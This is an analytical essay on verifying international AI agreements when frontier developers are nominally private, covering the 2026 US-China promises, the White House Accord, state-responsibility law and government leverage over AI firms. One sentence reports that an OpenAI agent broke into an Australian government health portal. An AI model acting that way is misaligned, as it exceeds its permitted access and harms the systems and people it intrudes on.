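# Verifying international AI commitments when frontier developers are nominally private firms

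## Why private AI developers complicate agreements between states

Governments make international agreements on artificial intelligence, but companies build the most capable AI systems. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability are called frontier developers. Most are nominally private, meaning that private shareholders legally own them, regardless of how much influence a government has over them in practice. This complicates verification, the process by which one party to an agreement gains evidence that another is keeping it. A government may secretly encourage a company to do something the government has promised to prevent, then deny responsibility when the company breaks the rules. International law has long had rules on when a private act counts as a state's, and inspectors under treaties on chemicals and nuclear material already enter private plants. It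 is much less settled how far these rules and inspection practices can be applied to AI.

### The promises of September 2026

In late September 2026 governments and companies made two sets of AI promises within five days.

One agreement came out of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House published its account on 25 September, and the Chinese government followed on the 26th. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides agree to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November 2026, and to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, compares the two versions. The American wording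 is almost identical, but it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to AI, and says the exchange is due "by" November rather than in November.

Neither AI passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or gives either side a way to check what the other reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The two governments made the promises themselves, and neither passage mentions a company.

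That omission matters because many of the incidents would start inside companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model carrying out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government health portal. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). If the portal had been Chinese, American officials could have used the channel only after learning of the breach themselves, most likely from OpenAI, and the September texts do not require OpenAI to tell them. If Beijing had heard late or never, it could not have known whether American officials had kept quiet or had been unaware of the breach.

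The other set of promises came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

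- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

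The companies also committed to working to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. This is more detailed than anything in the US-China texts, and an outside auditor is a real check. But the auditor's reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers gives any government, let alone a foreign one, a right to see them.

The Accord adds no legal duty either. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles" and said the commitments were voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and an official to oversee the agreement, and the text allows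 for the steps to become law later. The report also says the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed and told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

### What followed the US-China announcement

The US and Chinese governments have made little progress on working together on AI safety. By 2 October, Trump was turning down calls for joint work, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more open to cooperation in a speech on 10 November, and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Bessent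 gave no start date for the incident channel and no details of how either side would handle an alert, EconoTimes noted in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records no new AI agreement, session of the dialogue or opening of the channel. Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

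A day later Bessent was more specific, announcing that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's remark about human control is consistent with this, but the Xinhua account contains no such agreement, so the claim seems to rest on one side's description of a conversation. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), more than a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

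The Asia Society warned of roughly this outcome before the September summit. Its *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that governments need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-through. Without them, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". So far, there is little public evidence of even a channel.

### Treaties, political commitments and company pledges

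People use "commitment" for all of these promises and for treaties, which work quite differently. A wronged state's options after a broken promise depend on who made the promise and whether they meant it to be legally binding.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Its title matters little. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain. A state that breaks a treaty is subject to the rules of state responsibility, which determine when a state is responsible for breaking an international obligation and what consequences follow.

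States also make political commitments, which they do not intend to be legally binding. A state that breaks one loses trust, and perhaps the next agreement, but nobody gains a legal claim against it. The dialogue and the incident channel look like political commitments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, wrote as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement, and the outcome documents that appeared soon afterwards do little to change that. A lawyer could argue that the commitments are legally binding by citing the Qatar case and the word "agree" in both texts. Even if that argument succeeded, the states would be obliged only to hold talks and open a line of communication, and no company could breach that obligation by training a model.

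A company's own pledge is even further from a treaty. National law may sometimes give it force, such as when a false statement misleads customers or investors, but a foreign government is not a party to it and gains no rights under it. The Accord is a pledge of this kind, although a head of state also signed it. States can bind themselves by public declaration: in 1974 the same court held that France had done so when its president and ministers announced an end to nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Accord is unlikely to be treated the same way, because its steps are for companies to take and "morally binding" comes close to meaning "not legally binding".

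Anthropic provided a purer example two months later, on 30 November, when Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, usually takes much of the computing. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

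There is no particular reason to doubt the announcement, but a Chinese official would have trouble confirming it. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so its chips stay busy and its data centres keep drawing power. To tell a paused pretraining run from an active one, the official would need the company's logs, measurements at the chips, or someone inside the company, and China has no right to any of these. If Anthropic changed its mind and began the run in December, neither it nor the United States would have broken a promise to China.

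### The two conditions for state responsibility

The basic rule is short. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote it down in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but which courts widely treat as a statement of the law. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct, whether an action or a failure to act, meets two conditions:

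1. The conduct is attributable to the state under international law.
2. The conduct breaches an international obligation that is in force for that state at the time.

In law, attribution means treating the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state. Identifying who carried out an act such as a cyberattack is a separate, technical task. The conduct of ministries, armies and police forces is attributed to the state, but a private company's conduct ordinarily is not, and the exceptions are narrow. Under the best-known test, effective control, the state must have directed or controlled the particular operation.

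Each condition can fail while the other holds. If the US Department of Defense began the largest training run in history tomorrow, the run would clearly be attributable to the United States, but it would not breach the September texts, because they do not limit training. Under today's commitments, then, the question of whether a state is responsible for a company's actions hardly arises. It will arise once states accept a real limit, and an invented case is more useful than the public record for examining that situation.

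### An example: Firm X and the 10^26 limit

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have ratified a treaty. The treaty prohibits any training run above 10^26 computing operations from starting in either state without advance notice to the other and testing by outside evaluators. It has no clause on what each state must do about its companies.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting to the government. Performing that many operations would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, announced in 2022, about a month if each managed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips would draw well over 100 megawatts. This requires a large data center, and a government will often have been involved in its permits, grid connection or chip supply.

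Firm X, a private company in A, starts such a run. It gives no notice and arranges no outside tests. Four different histories could lie behind this:

- **Variant 1.** A ministry in A ordered the run.
- **Variant 2.** Officials hinted that a stronger model would be welcome, and supplied power and chips. Nobody gave an order.
- **Variant 3.** Officials knew about the run and did nothing.
- **Variant 4.** Officials did not know.

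B eventually notices something, perhaps a jump in the abilities of X's next product or a data centre using more electricity than its declared work would explain, and protests. A replies that X is a private company and that the government had no part in its decision. This reply is false if a ministry gave the order, misleading if officials hinted and helped, accurate but incomplete if they merely knew, and true if they did not know. B hears the same reply in all four cases. A also benefits in all of them, because a company that it can tax, regulate and buy from now has a stronger model.

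Variant 2 is probably the hardest to verify, because governments openly help companies build data centres for ordinary economic reasons. On the day of the Accord, Trump repeated his support for rapid data centre expansion, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such support would look much the same from abroad whether or not officials meant it to enable a forbidden training run, so B could document every megawatt and chip and still not know what A intended.

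### The deniability argument

The example suggests a general argument that agreements between states cannot hold private developers. It has four premises.

1. Treaties bind states, not companies.
2. A company's act is a breach only if it counts as the state's act.
3. Showing that it counts as the state's act requires proof that the government directed it.
4. Outsiders cannot get that proof.

Therefore a state can profit from a violation and escape responsibility for it.

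Better drafting might close the legal gaps described in premises 1 to 3, but premise 4 describes a lack of evidence, which calls for inspectors, measurements or informants.

The argument also fits some variants better than others. It fits variant 1 exactly, because A directed the run and is legally responsible whether or not anyone can prove it, but without proof A avoids having to answer for it. In variant 2, A might escape responsibility even if B obtained every document, because a hint backed by a power line may not amount to direction. In variants 3 and 4, there is no direction to prove. If the argument is right, officials in A need not conspire with X, because they can leave the company alone and avoid looking at what it does.

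Each premise can be challenged. Premise 1 is right about who the parties are, but a treaty can require them to bind their companies through national law. Premise 2 looks the easiest to challenge. A state may owe due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm or breaches by private actors under its jurisdiction. If so, A's own inaction in variant 3 could be the wrongful act, even if X's conduct is not treated as A's. B might also read "no training run may start" as a guarantee by A about everything that happens on its territory, which would put even variant 4 in doubt. Premise 3 is too strong if the law attributes private conduct to a state on any ground besides direction. Premise 4 depends on how much proof a judge or rival government demands and what access B negotiated before the problem arose.

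The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that B will do nothing until it has proof. Unlike a court, B's government can act on suspicion alone, by suspending cooperation or starting its own large training run. That limits what A can gain from a false denial, but it is bad for the treaty, because B may act on the same suspicion when A's denial is true.

The argument can do damage even without a violation. If B's negotiators find it convincing, they will discount A's signature from the start and ask what A can make its companies do. Chinese officials already seem to be asking a version of this question. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about "whether the U.S. has sufficient regulation around the most advanced AI models". That concern is closer to variant 4, in which a government means what it signs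 but does not know what its companies are running, than to variant 1.

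## How governments own, direct and pressure AI companies

Chinese officials doubt that Washington has enough control over American AI companies, while many Americans assume that Beijing has complete control over Chinese ones. The term "nominally private" fits both views because it doesn't specify what a government can make a company do.

### Five channels of influence

A government can influence a private developer in at least five ways, which differ in what they can achieve and in what an outsider could later find out.

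- **Ownership and board seats.** A shareholder with enough votes, or with special rights, can appoint directors, block a sale and learn the company's plans from inside. Company registers usually show the stake, but not what a director said in a meeting.
- **Contracts and subsidies.** A government can pay for models, chips or electricity and attach conditions. A company that is willing to lose the money can refuse. Award notices and budgets record most payments, except secret ones.
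- **Legal powers to compel.** A statute may let officials order a company to supply a product, hand over information or stop an activity, with penalties for refusal. Orders are usually written down, but the law may forbid the company to disclose them.
- **Licences and export permits.** Officials decide whether a company may launch a service, sell abroad or accept a foreign buyer. This is mainly a power to stop things, although officials can ask for something in return for a permit. The files mostly stay inside the ministry.
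- **Informal pressure.** A meeting, a phone call or a hint about future contracts can concern anything at all, since no statute sets its limits. It may leave no record.

Informal pressure gets much of its force from the other four channels. A company that needs a permit next month is more likely to grant a minister's request, and the request will not appear in the permit file.

### The United States as customer and regulator

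The US government's closest tie to frontier developers is as a customer. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of one of these relationships, the one with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the department had used "Claude Gov", a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

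The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government powers over companies that go beyond buying from them. The best-known power lets the president require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. Such an order carries a priority rating, a delivery date and a signature, so it leaves a clear record. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry, and was the basis for President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large training runs. It is much less clear that the government could use the Act to force a company to rewrite its terms of use or train a model it did not want to.

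Government bodies also test models before release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and included no announced power to block a release. Military testing has more force because a purchase depends on the result. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and that Anthropic does not supervise the evaluation. Officials can learn what a finished model can do from either kind of test, but they would not necessarily learn that a training run had started.

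Ownership has mattered less. The best-known recent federal stake in the AI industry is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the company, without a board seat. Export permits also mostly concern chips, but in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

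### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US government used several of these channels against one developer at once.

The dispute was about terms of use. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model once the department had it.

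On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work. Hegseth warned that the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the company's restrictions on use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the department would be calling a company it considered indispensable a danger.

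Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, noted that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by then. The department made its formal determination on 3 March and notified Anthropic on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

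Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, and they ended differently.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order the contractor boycott. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

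The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress assigned challenges under that law to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which declined to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

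Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

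The dispute is strong evidence that an American developer can refuse a direct demand from the Defense Department and survive, but it is also evidence that refusing can be very expensive. As Lawfare pointed out before Lin's ruling, even if Anthropic wins everything, the government can still punish a supplier in ordinary ways, such as ending contracts, declining to renew them or telling its main contractors not to use the company on particular projects.

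Two other features matter more for a treaty. First, a government does not need control over every developer if one of them is willing to do what it wants. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Second, the public knows about the emails, the ultimatum and the two threats largely because Anthropic refused and went to court. If Amodei had accepted on 26 February, there would have been a revised contract and perhaps a press release, so known cases of pressure probably overrepresent the ones that failed.

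### Shareholdings, Party committees and legal duties in China

Beijing has some channels that Washington lacks, but evidence of how it uses them on AI developers is patchy.

State shareholdings can be very small. In April 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest AI developers. The purchase gave the fund one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The stake appears in the company register. Most accounts link it to control over online content, and there is no public evidence that the fund's director has influenced a training run.

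Party committees are more common. Under the Communist Party's constitution, any organization with at least three full Party members should have a Party branch, and Chinese company law requires firms to support its activities. In a state-owned company, the committee has a leading role in major decisions. In a private one, it has a weaker formal role, which is to guide the firm and see that it follows the law. ByteDance had a Party committee by 2018, when a regulator ordered the company to close a popular joke app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized and promised to strengthen Party-building in the company. The committee had not kept ByteDance out of trouble, and the regulator's order forced the change.

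The law foreign governments cite most often is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches, but a company would have little room to refuse a request and could not lawfully tell anyone about it. In June 2025 a senior American official alleged that DeepSeek, a leading developer in Hangzhou, was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. Even if true, the allegation does not show that anyone invoked Article 7. Because companies must keep requests secret, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that the law goes unused.

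Chinese authorities also limit where people and companies can go. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's owner was holding their passports. Such restrictions keep knowledge in the country and make it harder for an employee who knows about a hidden training run to tell a foreign government.

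Manus, which makes AI agents rather than frontier models, is the clearest case of government control over a company's future. It developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). In April 2026, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July.

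Officials in Beijing failed to stop the company from moving to Singapore, but they later stopped an American buyer from keeping it. They did so with a public, written order, which suggests that Beijing does not always prefer quiet methods.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

China's more general tool is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministries had already added battery-making techniques in a July 2025 revision, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*.

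Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, counts 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions across all sectors. Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, or of high-performing agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, which 荣 lists:

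- training used at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The draft has separate thresholds for agents, such as the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once or to choose correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90% of the time.

The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed its parameter threshold, according to Chan (2026) in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so in practice their open versions would escape the controls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the threshold, but it ranks in the top ten. It is also exempt because its weights are published. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters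 and is closed, so it would not be exempt. The controls would therefore mainly affect closed and unreleased models.

The controls cover selling or licensing the technology abroad, changes in company control that involve foreigners, and installing an unpublished restricted model overseas. They do not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies had to begin registering certain transfers on 16 October, before any final rule. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

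The first threshold is the same number as in the invented treaty between A and B, but it would apply to exports rather than training. A Chinese Firm X could train a model with 10^27 operations without an export licence as long as the technology stayed in China. The draft might still help indirectly with a training limit, because a company has to work out how much computing its model used to know whether it needs a licence. Its application could give the ministry a record of that figure, though a foreign government would have no right to see it.

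### Companies that refused or got their way

The picture of full control fails in both countries, though the American evidence is much better.

AI companies have also helped stop rules before they became law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom had other reasons too, including pressure from politicians. California passed a lighter law in 2025.

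The government also depends on the companies for new products, which makes it hard to punish a company thoroughly. In April 2026, while it was defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic over Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

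The best AI example from China is DeepSeek's choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the model. If the report is right, DeepSeek tried to do what officials encouraged and switched back for technical reasons, which is weaker evidence of independence from the government than a refusal would be.

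Companies have refused requests outside AI. The same newspaper reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Their defiance did not last: in November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and long restructurings followed.

Chinese companies may have shaped rules more successfully. China's April 2023 draft regulation on generative AI would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, in July, asked them to take effective measures to improve it, and excluded models not offered to the public. Companies had objected to the draft, but so had academics, and officials were worried about falling behind the United States. Something similar may have happened in 2026. In July, according to AsiaOne,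 officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, another leading developer. The October draft did not restrict ordinary online access. The companies would have wanted this outcome, but no public evidence shows that they brought it about.

A Chinese company can in principle sue a ministry. No leading AI developer is known to have done so over anything resembling Anthropic's dispute.

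### The two systems compared

| Channel | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and board seats | Best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat | A state-backed fund has 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a board seat; Party committees are common |
| Contracts and subsidies | Large defence agreements, some with disputed terms on the public record | Local governments subsidize power and computing; public detail on defence work is thin |
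| Legal powers to compel | Defense Production Act, threatened against Anthropic but not used; courts can review | Broad duty to assist intelligence work in secret; no confirmed use against a leading developer |
| Licences and export permits | Mostly chips; a rule on model weights withdrawn in 2025 | Blocked the sale of Manus; draft controls on advanced models |
| Informal pressure | Private demands and public threats, exposed by a lawsuit | Travel limits and private talks, known mainly from press reports |

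China's government probably has more power over its AI developers than the US government has over American ones. It imposes broader legal duties on companies, it has people inside them, and they have fewer ways to challenge its demands. But the two countries differ even more in how much outsiders can see, and people easily mistake this for a difference in control. American pressure looks messier than Chinese pressure partly because US courts publish emails, while nobody publishes the arguments between Chinese companies and their government.

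If A in the Firm X example resembles the United States, a direct order to X (variant 1) has a fair chance of becoming public, because X may refuse, sue or leak it. But A may also have trouble stopping X, even if it sincerely wants to. If A resembles China, it will find it easier both to stop X and to hide an order. In either country, variant 2 would look like ordinary industrial policy. Whether hints and help could make X's training run legally the state's own act is a separate question.

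## When a company's act counts as the state's act

A company's act does not count as the state's act by default. The International Law Commission (2007) notes in the commentary to its 2001 articles that a state could in theory answer for everyone linked to it by nationality or incorporation. International law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organization and partly to respect the autonomy of people and companies acting on their own account. If Firm X decides by itself to start a training run above 10^26 operations, the run is X's act, even if State A registered X, taxes it and approved its data centre.

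The Commission's articles list the exceptions. Four of them could apply to an AI developer, and B needs only one. No other exceptions apply unless the state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee, which a treaty could require.

### State organs

Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in an official capacity counts as the state's act. An organ is any person or body with that status under the state's own law, such as a ministry, a court, the army or a mayor. Rank and level of government make no difference. If a provincial energy department in A ordered X to begin the run, B would not need to show that anyone in A's national government knew.

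Under article 7, an official act remains the state's even if the official exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions. Spain's government explained in 1898, in a note that the International Law Commission quotes, that without such a rule there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. The rule prevents a government from disowning its own official, but it does not help B when A disowns a private company.

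Whether a body is a state organ depends on a country's practice as well as its written law. This matters for China, where Communist Party bodies make many decisions that ministries make elsewhere. An order to a company from a senior Party body would probably count as the state's order, whatever the body's formal status. A Party committee inside a private company is a harder case, because its members are usually employees and its formal role is weaker.

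State ownership does not make a company an organ of the state. International law generally treats a company as separate from its owner, even when the state created the company by a special law. The exception is a company that serves as "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion".

The International Court of Justice (2007) described a related exception in the Bosnian Genocide case. A group with no official status can count as an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Everything the group does in that role is then the state's act, so the Court made the test very hard to meet. It treated disagreements over strategy between Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb leaders as evidence that the Bosnian Serbs had some real independence. By that standard, Anthropic's public refusal of the Defense Department's terms in February 2026 would be strong evidence that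 the company is not an organ of the United States. A shell company that a ministry set up to hold the ministry's chips, with no managers or money of its own, might count as an organ.

### Companies with governmental powers

Article 5 covers bodies other than state organs that national law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". The company must also be using that authority when it acts. The International Law Commission gives as examples a security firm whose guards detain and discipline prisoners, and an airline with delegated powers over immigration. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys carriages.

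Neither the size of the state's shareholding nor the degree of government control is decisive here, so private and state-owned companies are in the same position. B would therefore not have to prove that A controlled X's decision, because a company can exercise public power at its own discretion and still act for the state. But even full state ownership would not help B if X was doing ordinary business.

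Training a model looks like ordinary business. For article 5 to apply, X would need a legal power, such as the power to license other developers, and the breach would have to come from using that power. A contract to supply a ministry with AI is not enough by itself, and neither is a general law that allows companies to train models.

B could argue that some training is governmental. The Commission did not define "governmental", but thought that it depends on a society's history and traditions, how the law grants a power, for what purpose, and how far the company must account to the government for using it. If A's legislature named X the national developer of military AI, gave it a public computing centre and made it report to a minister, a tribunal might well agree with B. No leading American or Chinese developer is publicly known to have such a status. Since 2017, China's science ministry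 has chosen companies such as Baidu and Alibaba to lead national AI platforms, but that role does not give them public powers.

### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 is the most likely basis for attributing an ordinary private developer's conduct to the state. It applies if the state instructed, directed or controlled the company in carrying out that conduct. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the rule. The conduct does not have to be governmental.

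For state-owned companies, the International Law Commission again starts from the principle that a company is separate from its owner. It cites a claim by the American drilling company SEDCO before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries created in 1981 to settle disputes arising from the Iranian revolution. Iran's state oil company had in effect seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, tribunals attributed a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result.

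How a state uses its shareholding therefore matters more than the size of the holding. A training run could in principle count as the state's act even if a state fund held only 1% of the company, provided that the fund's director on the board passed on a ministry's order for the run and the company obeyed. A state that owned the whole company but left the decision to the managers would not be responsible for the run on this ground.

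X might also go further than officials asked, for example by breaking the treaty limit to deliver a better model that A requested. Whether the breach counts as A's act then depends on whether it was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. A state that gives lawful instructions does not normally take on the risk that a company will carry them out unlawfully. But if A had effective control of the run, the run would still be A's act even if X ignored some of A's instructions.

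### Nicaragua: why money and equipment were not enough

The leading cases on control concern armed groups, not companies. In the early 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice reached different conclusions about two groups of people the United States had paid.

One set was Latin American operatives working for the CIA, which apparently called them "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". In early 1984 they laid mines in Nicaraguan ports on the agency's instructions. They also attacked oil installations and a naval base, with American boats, weapons and planning. The Court attributed these operations to the United States, although President Reagan had said on television that Nicaraguan rebels planted the mines. A former contra leader said the CIA had told his group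 to claim responsibility for some of the attacks, but the Court considered his account of the attacks probably hearsay.

The other set was the contras themselves. Nicaragua wanted the United States held responsible for their killings and kidnappings of civilians. The Court found that US authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the main contra group. Press reports put the contra force at 500 men in December 1981 and 12,000 in November 1983. For at least part of the war, the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American help.

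The Court still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred, and the evidence fell short in several ways:

- Nicaragua argued that every offensive followed new American funding, so Washington must have decided the timing. The Court accepted that an offensive could not begin until the money was available, but this did not show that Washington had provided it to start a particular offensive.
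- The threat of cutting off aid gave the United States the potential to control the contras. The Court did not have enough evidence of how far it had used that potential.
- The contras went on fighting after US military aid ended in autumn 1984, which suggested that they were not completely dependent on it.
- The contras could have committed the abuses without American control, even if Washington had a general influence over them.

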